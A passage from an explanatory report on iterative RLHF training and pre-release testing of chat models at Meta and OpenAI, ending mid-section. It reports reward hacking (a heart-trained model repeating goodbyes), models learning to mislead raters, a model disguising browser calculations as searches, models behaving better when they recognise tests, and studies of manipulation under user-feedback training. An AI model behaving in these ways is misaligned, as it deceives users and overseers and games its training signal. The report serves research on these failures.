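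Annotators judge part of this sample, and the team trains its reward models on the accumulated judgements. One scores each reply separately and later guides reinforcement learning. The other takes two replies together as input, and the team uses it only for evaluation, as a partly independent check.

The team then uses the scores to choose examples for the new model to imitate, a method called rejection sampling. For each prompt, it picks the most suitable of several candidate chat models, has that model write $k$ replies, and scores them all. It keeps the best reply if its score reaches a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise drops the prompt. The threshold is needed because the best reply may still be bad, but it probably also discards too many long conversations, because they tend to score lower anyway. The candidates include versions with 405 billion parameters, which are too expensive to run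 for the public, so the 70-billion-parameter model in the product partly learns by imitating larger ones. The team rebuilds this dataset from recent traffic for every version.

SFT comes next, starting from Llama 3.1 70B. The training data include selected replies from user and internal chats, safety examples, examples of using tools such as search and image generation, corrections for known faults, and the general data that Meta had used to fine-tune Llama 3.1. This stage gives the model a sound starting point for all the product's tasks.

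A short DPO stage follows, using a small set of preference pairs about safety, images and general behaviour. Nie and colleagues call it a patch for urgent safety and style problems. If a fault turns up shortly before release, the team can write pairs that show it and train on them without rebalancing the rest of the data. The pairs come partly from other models, which matters less for a small correction than for the main training.

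The last stage, online reinforcement learning, is the most directly aimed at engagement. The team first used an online form of DPO, which makes pairs from the model's latest replies. It later switched to a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each reply's score with those of other replies to the same prompt. In an A/B test where both methods started from the same model, GRPO produced 1.52% more engagement breadth than online DPO, probably because it uses every score.

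This stage trains the model on only one reply at a time. The conversation up to that point is fixed, and nobody simulates what the user would say next. That makes training much simpler, but the model gets no direct credit for a clarifying question that leads to a better answer two turns later.

### Why fresh data matters

Nie and colleagues tested the effect of recent prompts by running reinforcement learning twice from the same starting model, once with prompts from the latest version's traffic and once with prompts from earlier versions' traffic. In an A/B test, the model trained on recent prompts had 10.6% higher engagement depth and 1.6% higher breadth. Switching algorithms had changed breadth by a similar amount, but the gain in depth is far larger than most teams could expect from a change that requires no new method.

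In both runs the model wrote its own replies during training, so only the conversations leading up to them differed. Conversations from the latest traffic include earlier messages from the latest version, so they resemble the situations the new version will face. Nie and colleagues attribute the gain to this resemblance. But the gain could also come from recent prompts reflecting what users have been talking about lately, and the test can't separate the two explanations. Either way, a company can act on the result by using recent traffic.

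Fresh judgements also matter because no fixed dataset can cover the whole range of possible replies, whose number grows exponentially with their length. Xiong and colleagues show that methods using a fixed dataset can be sure of finding the best model only if the data have that coverage. Models also change a lot during training. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites Anthropic's training curves, where the model's replies had become on average more than $e^{25}$ times, or about 70 billion times, as likely as under the starting model. In a reply of 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), that takes only a rise of about 10% in the probability of each token. A reward model trained on the starting model's replies would have had almost no examples like the new ones.

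Xiong and colleagues' remedy is to collect judgements in rounds. In each round, one model is trained to perform as well as possible given the data so far, while another writes replies that differ from the first model's in ways the data barely cover. People compare the two models' replies, and their judgements are added to the data for the next round. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and scores are a weighted sum of $d$ known features of a reply, then with large enough batches the number of rounds needed to get close to the best model grows roughly in proportion to $d$. Nobody knows the features that human preferences depend on, so a company can't use this result to plan its rounds. But the theory explains why comparing a model's replies with slightly different ones should be more useful than collecting more comparisons like those it already has.

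Dong and colleagues published a recipe for putting the theory into practice. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, then ran three rounds of DPO with 20,000 prompts each. For each prompt, the current model wrote several replies, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a preference pair. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, was 10.2% after SFT alone, 22.5% after DPO on a fixed dataset, and 31.3% after the three rounds. Scores on knowledge, mathematics and coding tests differed little between the model trained on the fixed dataset and the one trained in rounds.

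A single reward model, trained in advance on public data, judged these new replies in every round because the team couldn't afford human annotators. The gain therefore came from judging the model's current replies, without any new information about what people want. A company that also collects new human judgements of similar quality should do at least as well, because it can use them to correct its reward model's mistakes.

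### The first repeated rounds

Anthropic tried this before chat models were widely available. Bai and colleagues had found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, and suspected that the training data had too few examples of very good replies. They trained the best model they could, had crowdworkers chat with it and compare its replies, added the comparisons to the existing data, and trained again, roughly weekly for about five weeks. Repeated training tends to make replies less varied, so they gave the crowdworkers several versions of the model at once.

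The rounds produced 22,000 comparisons of helpfulness, on top of 44,000 from the initial model and 52,000 from a model that used a reward model to select its best reply. To check that any improvement came from better data and not just more of it, the team trained two models with identical settings, one on the 44,000 initial comparisons and the other on the same number drawn equally from all three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model.

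That is good evidence for fresh data, but Bai and colleagues thought the quality of their crowdworkers had probably improved during the project, which may also have made the later comparisons better. The later replies were also harder to judge. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of the initial comparisons but only 67% of those from the weekly rounds. As a model improves, it probably learns less from the same number of judgements.

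Meta followed a similar schedule for Llama 2. Annotators supplied more than a million comparisons in weekly batches, and Meta trained five successive versions with human feedback. *Llama 2* explains that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when it has not been trained on replies from the latest model, so the team collected new comparisons before each new version. The first four versions used only rejection sampling, and the team added PPO for the fifth.

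The measured gain from these rounds depends on the judge. Meta's own reward models scored Llama 2 above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety from the third version onwards. Because these models might favour Llama 2, the team also used GPT-4 as a judge, which gave the latest version a smaller lead but still a win rate above 60%. When people compared the 70-billion-parameter model with ChatGPT for helpfulness on about 4,000 prompts, the result was close to even, with Llama 2 winning 36% of the time, tying 31.5% and losing 32.5%. The comparisons didn't all use the same prompts, but it would be unwise to take the reward models' figures at face value.

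For Llama 3, Meta ran six rounds, each with SFT followed by DPO. Meta also tried PPO, but DPO needed less computing power at this scale and did better, especially at following instructions. For each prompt, the latest model typically wrote 10 to 30 replies, and the reward model chose one as a training example for SFT. Annotators sometimes improved the reply they preferred, which gave the reward model three ranked replies to learn from instead of two. As the model got better, the team gave annotators more complex prompts that targeted its remaining weaknesses. At each stage, Meta also averaged the parameters of models trained with different data or settings, so the result depended less on any one run.

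Repeating the training rounds did not guarantee progress. Meta found that training its largest Llama 3 model on its own programming answers didn't help and could make it worse. To solve this, the team ran the programs, gave the model any error messages, let it try again, and kept only solutions that passed every check. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. Conversational answers can't be tested by running them, so a chat model's rounds depend much more on human judgement for information that the model doesn't already have.

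### Continuing from the last version or starting again

At the start of each round, a company can continue training the version it has just released, or return to the original model and train it on better data. The choice affects what can carry over from an old version to a new one.

| Project | Where a new version starts | What carries over from earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Original model | All earlier comparisons, mixed with new ones |
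| *Llama 2* | Original model | At first, replies from the previous version only; later, the best from all versions |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Pre-trained model | All preference pairs for the reward model, mostly recent ones for DPO |
| Nie and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Accumulated judgements, fixes for known faults and general Llama 3.1 data |
| Dong and colleagues | Last version | Earlier training, with the original model kept as the reference |

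Dong and colleagues found that continuing halved their training time without any visible loss of performance. But they ran only three rounds, which may be too few for problems to build up.

The main argument for starting again is that a bad habit in the last version's parameters doesn't pass directly to the next. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared the options over four simulated rounds, using a chat model with 410 million parameters and a much larger model in place of human judges. Starting again each time was the most robust choice, though it left less room for improvement. Models that continued from earlier versions often failed to recover when an early round had over-optimised, raising the reward model's score while lowering real quality. Training the reward model on the pairs from every round worked much better than using only the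 latest pairs or a sample of fixed size. The models were tiny by commercial standards, and a simulated judge is more consistent than people are, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the size of the differences.

If a company does continue, it also has to choose the reference model for the KL penalty. Xiong and colleagues always use the original. Using the last version instead weakens the penalty over time. By the solution above, if the scores stay the same, each round multiplies a reply's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, so after $n$ rounds the total factor is $e^{nr/\beta}$, which is the same as dividing $\beta$ by $n$. In the example with the Hindi speaker and $\beta = 1$, one round takes the Hindi answer from 10% to 23%, and five rounds take it to 94%. With the original model as the reference, it would stay at 23%. The larger increase is welcome when it makes the model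 answer in the right language, but repeated rounds would amplify any small error in the scores in the same way. Within its reinforcement learning stage, Meta's team uses an intermediate option, a moving average of the starting model and later checkpoints.

Starting again doesn't prevent forgetting by itself, since a model can also lose abilities within a round. The third version of Llama 2 learned only from replies by the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta reports that adding the best replies from all earlier versions fixed the problem, but it gives no figures. CharacterFlywheel includes general Llama 3.1 data for the same reason, with mixed success. Its seventh version scored 79.5% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 83.6% for the Llama model it was based on. It scored 50.5% on a test of hard mathematics, compared with 68.0%, and 66.6% on one programming test,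 compared with 86.0%. Meta may have accepted these losses because few people ask an AI character to solve equations, but they would be serious for a general assistant.

Many teams combine the two approaches by fine-tuning an older model on replies written by the latest one. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF (2023)* found it far more efficient to sample from a model that kept improving than from the starting model. To test ways to prevent forgetting, it collected the best of 32 replies throughout training and then fine-tuned the starting model on them. Llama 3 and CharacterFlywheel do something similar in every round. The new version learns from replies that recent versions wrote and a reward model selected, though it doesn't inherit the previous version's parameters. A bad habit can therefore carry over to the new version if the reward model scores it highly.

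## How a new version is tested before release

A newly trained candidate model may be worse than the version already in the product. In its May 2025 post-mortem, OpenAI said it checked for this by running the candidate on fixed sets of test prompts, having experienced staff chat with it, evaluating its safety, and finally giving it to a small number of users in an A/B test. Meta's process is similar but relies more on annotators who compare the new version with the old one.

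Of these checks, OpenAI described only the safety evaluations as able to block a launch, and most of those dealt with direct harm by malicious users. It also tested for hallucination and deception, but used the results mainly to track progress. A model that invented more facts than its predecessor could therefore have been released if it did well on other tests. In the same document, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was an imperfect measurement or a tester's impression.

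### Fixed test sets

An offline test set is a collection of prompts that the company gives to every candidate version before any user sees that version. OpenAI's sets cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Meta runs public benchmarks, mainly to check that training for engagement hasn't damaged general abilities. It also counts known faults in replies to user prompts, using simple rules to count emojis and lists and an LLM grader to identify preachy replies and false refusals.

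These tests take little effort to run, and because both versions answer the same prompts, a difference in score can't come from one having easier questions. They are good at catching regressions. For example, version 5 of Meta's model scored ten points lower than version 4 on one programming test, and the score recovered in version 6. But they miss faults that nobody has written a test for.

A test can also reward the wrong thing, such as length. HealthBench, which OpenAI uses to test answers to health questions, gives points for useful content, so longer answers have more chances to score. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.1 scores slightly higher than the older GPT-5 without this adjustment (64.2 to 63.1), but clearly lower with it (50.9 to 57.7). The test can't show whether readers would have valued the extra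 length.

### How far LLM graders agree with people

Many offline scores come from LLM graders, so they are only as reliable as those graders. Studies from 2026 found that LLM graders agreed with people closely in some cases and almost not at all in others, depending on the task and on which people the researchers asked.

LLM graders agree closely with people when the right answer is well defined. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested three LLM graders on whether two records describe the same thing. Their kappa with the consensus of two annotators was 0.74 to 0.87, compared with 0.90 between the annotators. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) is closer to release testing, because people and a grader checked chat replies for specific violations of a written rubric. The grader agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time, about as often as annotators agreed with one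 another (88.9%).

Results are worse when the question calls for more judgement. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three graders and three people scored legal reasoning about human rights cases. The graders' agreement with one another on comprehensiveness was 0.41, where 1 is perfect, while the people's was only 0.09. Yet each grader's scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the people's average. Graders can evidently share habits that people don't, so agreement between two graders is weak evidence that either is right. But the people barely agreed with one another, so their average is also a poor standard, which may explain part of the mismatch.

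A grader's agreement with people can depend more on which people are chosen than on which grader is used. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one grader's scores for 1,600 summaries with two existing sets of human ratings. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts, but 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so random rating doesn't explain the gap. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the grader's did, so the two groups seem to have valued different things. A company that checks its grader against safety specialists therefore can't assume that the grader's scores would also match users' opinions.

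Graders may also be least reliable on the requests that matter most for safety. *SciIntBench* (2026) tested whether models would help with breaches of research integrity, with requests framed in five ways. Two LLM graders gave the same verdict on 96.3% of replies. But in an audit of 997 replies, agreement among people and between people and graders was lowest on covert requests, which malicious users have good reason to make.

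### Side-by-side comparison by people

Meta's annotators compare versions by chatting with a character. At each turn they see one reply from the old model and one from the new, and choose the more engaging one. Software then picks one of the two replies at random to continue the conversation, regardless of which one the annotator preferred.

The random choice prevents a problem that would arise if the preferred reply always continued the chat: the model that won early would write most of the conversation. Chat models copy the style of earlier messages, so later turns would test how well the other model could continue in that style. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model, but the chat model's replies still went from an average of 0.2 emojis to 0.48 during training, which they attribute to emojis already in the conversations.

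The design produces a conversation that mixes replies from different models, unlike any a user would have. It may therefore miss faults that build up over a long chat with a single model, such as repetition or growing flattery.

Before the public launch, version 2 had a win rate of 51.3% over version 1, and versions 3 to 7 had win rates of 50.4%, 50.2%, 52.0%, 51.3% and 52.5%, each over the previous version. The win rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 37.4% for version 3 to 46.2% for version 7.

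Win rates this close to 50% require a lot of data. Suppose a team wants a 95% confidence level, meaning that it would see a difference only 5% of the time if the models were equally good. It also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the true win rate is $p$, the number of comparisons it needs is about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.25} + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p - 0.5)^2}$$

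The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen confidence and power. The team needs about 4,900 comparisons to detect a win rate of 52%, 3,100 for 52.5%, and 490,000 for 50.2%. The formula assumes that every comparison is independent, but one annotator's choices within one chat probably resemble one another, so the real requirement is higher.

Nie and colleagues give no margins of error for these win rates, and version 4's lead of 0.2 points could easily be chance. The six results are more convincing together, because if every version had been exactly as good as the last, the chance of all six landing above 50% would be 1 in 64. The real chance is somewhat higher, since the team tests several candidates and picks the best, which raises scores even without real progress.

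The comparison with GPT-4o provides a check on the small gains between versions. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each win rate corresponds to a gap between two scores, and these gaps can be added. Adding the gaps for the four steps from version 3 to version 7 gives an estimate that version 7 would beat version 3 in 56% of comparisons. The two versions' results against GPT-4o give an estimate of 59%. These estimates are close, so the small gains probably were real and accumulated.

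### What human raters miss

Even a large and precise comparison shows only which replies people prefer. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) investigated what those preferences depend on. One group of crowdworkers marked ten types of error in 900 replies, and another group rated the same replies from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

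Tone also affected whether people noticed errors. In a second experiment, the researchers instructed models to answer either assertively or cautiously, then checked a sample of the replies for errors. Crowdworkers tended to miss factual errors, and missed more of them in assertive replies. They thought cautious replies contained more errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. The correlation between assertiveness and overall quality ratings was 0.68.

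The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the researchers used their own judgements as the standard and knew what they were testing. Still, a new version could win a side-by-side comparison by sounding more confident without being more accurate, so a company that cares about accuracy has to check facts separately.

More worryingly, training on human approval may teach models to exploit these weaknesses. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. After RLHF, its accuracy had barely changed, but people approved its answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often. With one of the two reward models, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The team found a similar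 pattern for computer programs, which people had ten minutes to check.

This result is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim, though they acknowledge in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that their evidence is not comprehensive. For now, the original study is a poor basis for claiming that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading.

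One of its findings doesn't depend on the disputed training. Before any RLHF, people with three minutes and two possible answers were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Annotators who judge long or technical replies quickly may do little better.

### Expert testing by hand

OpenAI also has experienced model designers spend significant time talking to each candidate in sessions it calls "vibe checks". The testers know the Model Spec well and look for behaviour that doesn't fit it, but they also rely on taste. Meta similarly gives each finished version to user researchers, content specialists and data vendors through an internal interface.

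Hand testing can catch a fault that nobody has defined, since a tester can notice that something is odd before knowing how to measure it. But it can't show how common the fault is, and a tester may focus on the wrong thing. An expert's unease is also hard to weigh against good scores. In April 2025, OpenAI launched a version that had scored well despite expert testers' unease. It later said that it would give hand testing more weight, and planned to let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before launch.

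### Safety evaluations and Production Benchmarks

Safety evaluations test whether a model produces content that the company's policies forbid. New OpenAI models scored so well on the company's earlier test sets that the tests no longer distinguished them. OpenAI therefore introduced Production Benchmarks, built from difficult conversations in real traffic where its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. A grader checks each new reply against the relevant policy, and the score is the share of replies that do not break it. OpenAI tests the model without the product's filters, so the score reflects the model alone.

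OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so a score of 0.90 doesn't mean that one in ten ordinary conversations goes wrong. The selection may also make new models look better than they are. A new model with as many weaknesses as the old one, but in different places, will still do better on a test built from the old one's failures.

Scores from different system cards aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI changes its policies, graders and test conversations. In July 2026, for example, it merged its "harassment" test into "hate" and renamed "violence" as "gore". To compare models fairly, it reruns older models on the current test and puts all the scores in one table.

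Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI checked how well these benchmarks predict what happens after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they compared the benchmarks with a method that replays recent conversations. They removed the old model's last reply from each conversation, had the candidate write a new one, and used a grader to count violations. Because the conversations are a representative sample of eligible traffic, the result estimates the real rate of violations. In its July 2026 card, OpenAI used this method to forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies from one GPT-5.6 model would break its harassment policy.

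Across three releases of GPT-5 reasoning models, the real rate of some type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The hard prompts predicted the direction of the change in 7 of them, while replay predicted it in 12. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so the test couldn't register a change. In a more troubling miss, the failure rate on prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, while the real rate fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies.

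Replay's forecasts can also be inaccurate. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would use the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search 1.7 times per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Replay was most useful when behaviour had changed a lot, which is also when a company most needs a warning.

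Models can often recognise artificial tests, and a model that does may behave better than it would with users. Replay helps with this problem too. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) confirms that the company still uses the hard prompts for launch decisions. These prompts are a reasonable way to test how a model handles dangerous situations, which a random sample of conversations would rarely contain. They are much less suitable for estimating whether users will encounter more or less harm.

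### Rare harms and red teaming

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare harms. If a harm occurs in a fraction $p$ of conversations, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent conversations is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $p$, a tester needs that chance to be no more than 5%, which requires roughly

$$n = \frac{3}{p}$$

conversations without a single failure. Ruling out a harm as common as 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean conversations. In a product with 10 million conversations a day, a harm at that rate would still occur 1,000 times daily.

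Showing that the new version is no worse than the old one takes far more conversations. To detect a rate doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000 with the same confidence and power as before, a team needs about 235,000 conversations from each version.

Grader errors make this harder. If a grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations, and real cases occur in 1 in 10,000 conversations, it raises about ten false alarms for every real case, and people have to sort them out. If the grader misses real cases, the sample looks cleaner than it is.

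OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing one.

Companies therefore have to search for rare harms deliberately. In red teaming, people or software try to make the model misbehave. For the July 2026 release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. Red teaming can prove that a failure is possible, but it doesn't measure how often users will cause it. Finding no failures is reassuring only to the extent that the attackers were skilled and persistent.

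Meta deploys only models that pass both automated safety evaluation and red-team review. In May 2025, OpenAI said it red-teams frontier models and risky new product features, so it might not have red-teamed a routine update to ChatGPT's personality.

Large samples and deliberate attacks can also give different results. The August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on self-harm than its predecessor when simulated users tried to provoke it over long conversations. OpenAI saw no such decline in its online experiment, so it released the model and said it would investigate the difference. Both results could be correct, because a model can get worse in rare, difficult conversations without a visible change in ordinary traffic.

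### The A/B test

Of these checks, only an A/B test measures what real users do with the new version. Because the company assigns users at random, any difference between the groups too large to be chance must come from the change it made. OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, preferences between replies and usage patterns, while Meta looks mainly at engagement.

Meta's results for the eight versions after launch are below, each compared with the version in production at the time. The win rate, measured before release, is how often the reward model preferred the new version's replies to user prompts. The margins of error are for 95% confidence.

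| Version | Reward model win rate | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 |
| 9 | 53.6% | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 |
| 10 | 63.7% | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 |
| 11 | 66.5% | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 |
| 12 | 70.7% | +0.1% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 |
| 13 | 58.8% | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 |
| 14 | 68.1% | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 |
| 15 | 55.7% | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 |

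By these figures, six versions improved both measures. Nie and colleagues count seven, but version 8's breadth fell slightly. Only four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14) improved both by more than the margin of error. That is still a good record for a product already in wide use.

Some of the gain came from images rather than better conversation. Version 9 introduced image generation on request, which alone raised breadth by 1.7%, about as much as the whole version did. In version 10, characters began offering pictures unprompted, which Nie and colleagues call the main reason for that version's gain. Depth can fall when a new version attracts more casual users, even if nobody has become less engaged.

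The reward model was a mediocre predictor of these results. Its win rate was above 50% for all eight versions, so it predicted an improvement every time, including for the two versions that didn't improve both measures. The win rate correlated at 0.50 with the change in breadth and 0.11 with the change in depth. With so few versions, even the 0.50 correlation could be due to chance.

Human comparisons may be a better guide, but there is hardly any evidence. Meta published both human win rates and A/B results for only three versions, all before launch. Versions 2, 3 and 4 had win rates of 51.3%, 50.4% and 50.2%, and raised depth by 3.2%, 2.6% and 2.1%. The versions with higher win rates also raised depth more, but the margins of error are wide enough that this could be a coincidence.

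A one-week test can't detect harm that develops over months, and it is usually too small to detect rare harms. It will also favour a bad change if users like it. The offline scores don't reliably make up for these limits. They failed most clearly on version 12, which had the highest win rate of the eight versions and then lost engagement depth. Without that version, the correlation between win rate and breadth would have been 0.85.

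## What happens when repeated training exploits errors in the reward

Version 12's high reward model score and falling engagement are a sign of over-optimisation, in which training raises the score while real quality falls. Each new round of training can further exploit the reward model's errors, but it also brings new judgements that can correct them, so it isn't obvious in advance whether repetition makes the problem better or worse.

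### Why a higher score can mean a worse reply

A reward model learns to approximate human judgement from a limited number of comparisons, so it overrates some replies and underrates others. These errors do little harm when the model scores typical replies. But training favours the replies with the highest scores, and a reply can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

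Suppose that one reply in 1,000 contains a gushing compliment, which the reward model overrates so much that any reply containing it scores highest. If training picks the best of 4 replies, at least one will contain the compliment only 0.4% of the time, so the choice will almost always depend on the replies' other qualities. If training picks the best of 1,000, at least one will contain the compliment 63% of the time. A reward model that is useful under light training can therefore be harmful under heavy training.

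Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in 2023. Paying people to judge every reply would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. They then compared each proxy's score with the gold score as training went on. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes the typical result, in which the proxy's score almost always keeps rising, while the gold score rises for a time and then often falls. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

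That work covered a single round. Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds with the same kind of gold model, which judged new replies to 1,000 prompts in each round. When they kept all the old judgements and restarted the chat model each time, the proxy and gold scores moved closer together from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200, but by the fourth it stayed positive even past that point. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every design they tried.

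So repetition helped, at least in a simulation. But these experiments assume the gold model is correct, so they can only reveal errors in predicting its judgments. In a real product, the people judging the responses may also be wrong. If users reward flattery, a reward model that predicts their ratings perfectly will reward it too.

### Meta's version 12

The reward model seems to have failed to predict how version 12, which Meta dates to 25 November 2024, would perform. On user traffic, it scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time. On internal traffic, which comes from the staff and contractors who try out each model, the win rate was only 43.7%, down from 63.7% for version 11. In the A/B test, engagement breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%.

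Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably. They think the model had overfitted to the user traffic behind the reward model's training data. This explanation is plausible, but the A/B result is weaker than the word "failure" suggests. The margin of error on depth was 2.7 points, so a version that changed nothing would show a fall this large in about one of every 57 tests. An influx of casual users seems unlikely to have caused the fall, because breadth didn't rise.

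Meta's second reward model, which compares two replies directly, also failed to detect the problem and rated version 12 as better on 66.8% of user prompts. Both reward models were trained on the same pool of annotators' judgements, so they probably shared many errors.

After version 12, the team adopted a rule to keep the reward model win rate below 65%, and ideally around 60%. It also began to treat a large gap between the user and internal win rates as a warning.

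The 65% limit doesn't fit Meta's results well. It would have ruled out version 11 (66.5%) and version 14 (68.1%), which were among the most successful releases. Nie and colleagues count version 14, which came after the rule, among the versions that obeyed it, but their results table shows otherwise. Elsewhere they give the limit as 70%, which fits better. But there was only one bad version, and any limit between 68.1% and 70.7% would separate it from the good ones. The recovery in versions 13 to 15 doesn't show whether the limit helped, because the team changed its annotation guidelines and training data at the same time.

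The gap between the two win rates looks more useful. It was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version after launch. The evidence for this measure also comes from one failure, but there is a better reason to expect it to work again. If people really like a new version more, the improvement should usually show up in both kinds of conversation, whereas a quirk of the reward model may show up in only one.

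### The emojis that the reward model never scored

Nie and colleagues also report that version 12 used too many emojis. This is hard to reconcile with one of their tables, which shows emojis in 16.7% of version 12's replies and 22.7% of version 8's. The problem may have been the number of emojis in each reply, or the two measurements may have used different conversations.

The average number of emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning even when the team hid emojis from the reward model. This suggests that a reward model favouring emojis was not the only cause.

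The team attributes the increase in emojis to those already in the training conversations. Another possibility is that the reward model still favoured the excitable wording that tends to come with emojis, so training increased both. Repeating the experiment with emoji-free prompts would help to distinguish these explanations. In either case, removing emojis from the reward model's input did not stop training from increasing them.

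In response, Meta wrote software to remove overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown" from both the example replies and the conversations used as prompts in reinforcement learning, and repetitive phrases in live traffic fell by 60%.

This matters for repeated rounds because Meta trains each version on recent traffic, in which the previous version wrote the chatbot's side of the conversations. A habit can therefore pass to the new version through its training prompts, even though the new version starts from the original Llama model. Recent prompts raised engagement in Meta's tests, so using older ones to avoid this could lower engagement.

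### Training a model to collect hearts

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on users' Love reactions (hearts) to Meta AI. The model predicted the users' behaviour well, and the problem was what the reactions measured. Its predictions had tracked earlier A/B tests very closely, but the chat models in those tests had not been trained to get hearts. The team then made three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in how much weight hearts had during training. All three used weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Each version received at least a million prompts in an A/B test.

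| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

As intended, the training led users to give 28% more hearts. Because hearts are rare, this amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. But the training also lowered the helpfulness score, which came from a separate reward model rather than from people. The safety score fell too, by a similar amount in both heart-trained versions.

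Users often give a heart as they leave, and the model learned to behave as if they were leaving. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the stronger weight on hearts sometimes ended conversations for no reason and replied to each further message with another goodbye. Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking (exploiting the reward instead of doing the task well) only in this version, but the milder one nearly tripled its use of "bye".

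The goodbyes account for very little of the gain. Even if such messages are twice as likely as usual to get a heart, making them two percentage points more common should raise the total by only about 2%. Most of the 28% must have come from something else, probably the more cheerful tone the team noticed in the replies. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

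A team could easily spot the repeated goodbyes and train them away, but would find it much harder to tell whether a warmer tone is an improvement or just gets more hearts. In this case, the warmer tone came with a loss of helpfulness. Han's team suggests rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, which might prevent the worst of that loss, but they didn't test it.

### When a few users reward harmful replies

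In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on user approval could teach a model to do serious harm, rather than just annoy users with unnecessary goodbyes. Experimenting on vulnerable people would have been unethical, so they used language models to simulate the users.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training. In each round, simulated users chatted with the model and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers then updated the model with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), a method related to DPO that learns from replies labelled good or bad and doesn't need pairs, and began the next round with the updated model.

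The simulated users came in four groups:

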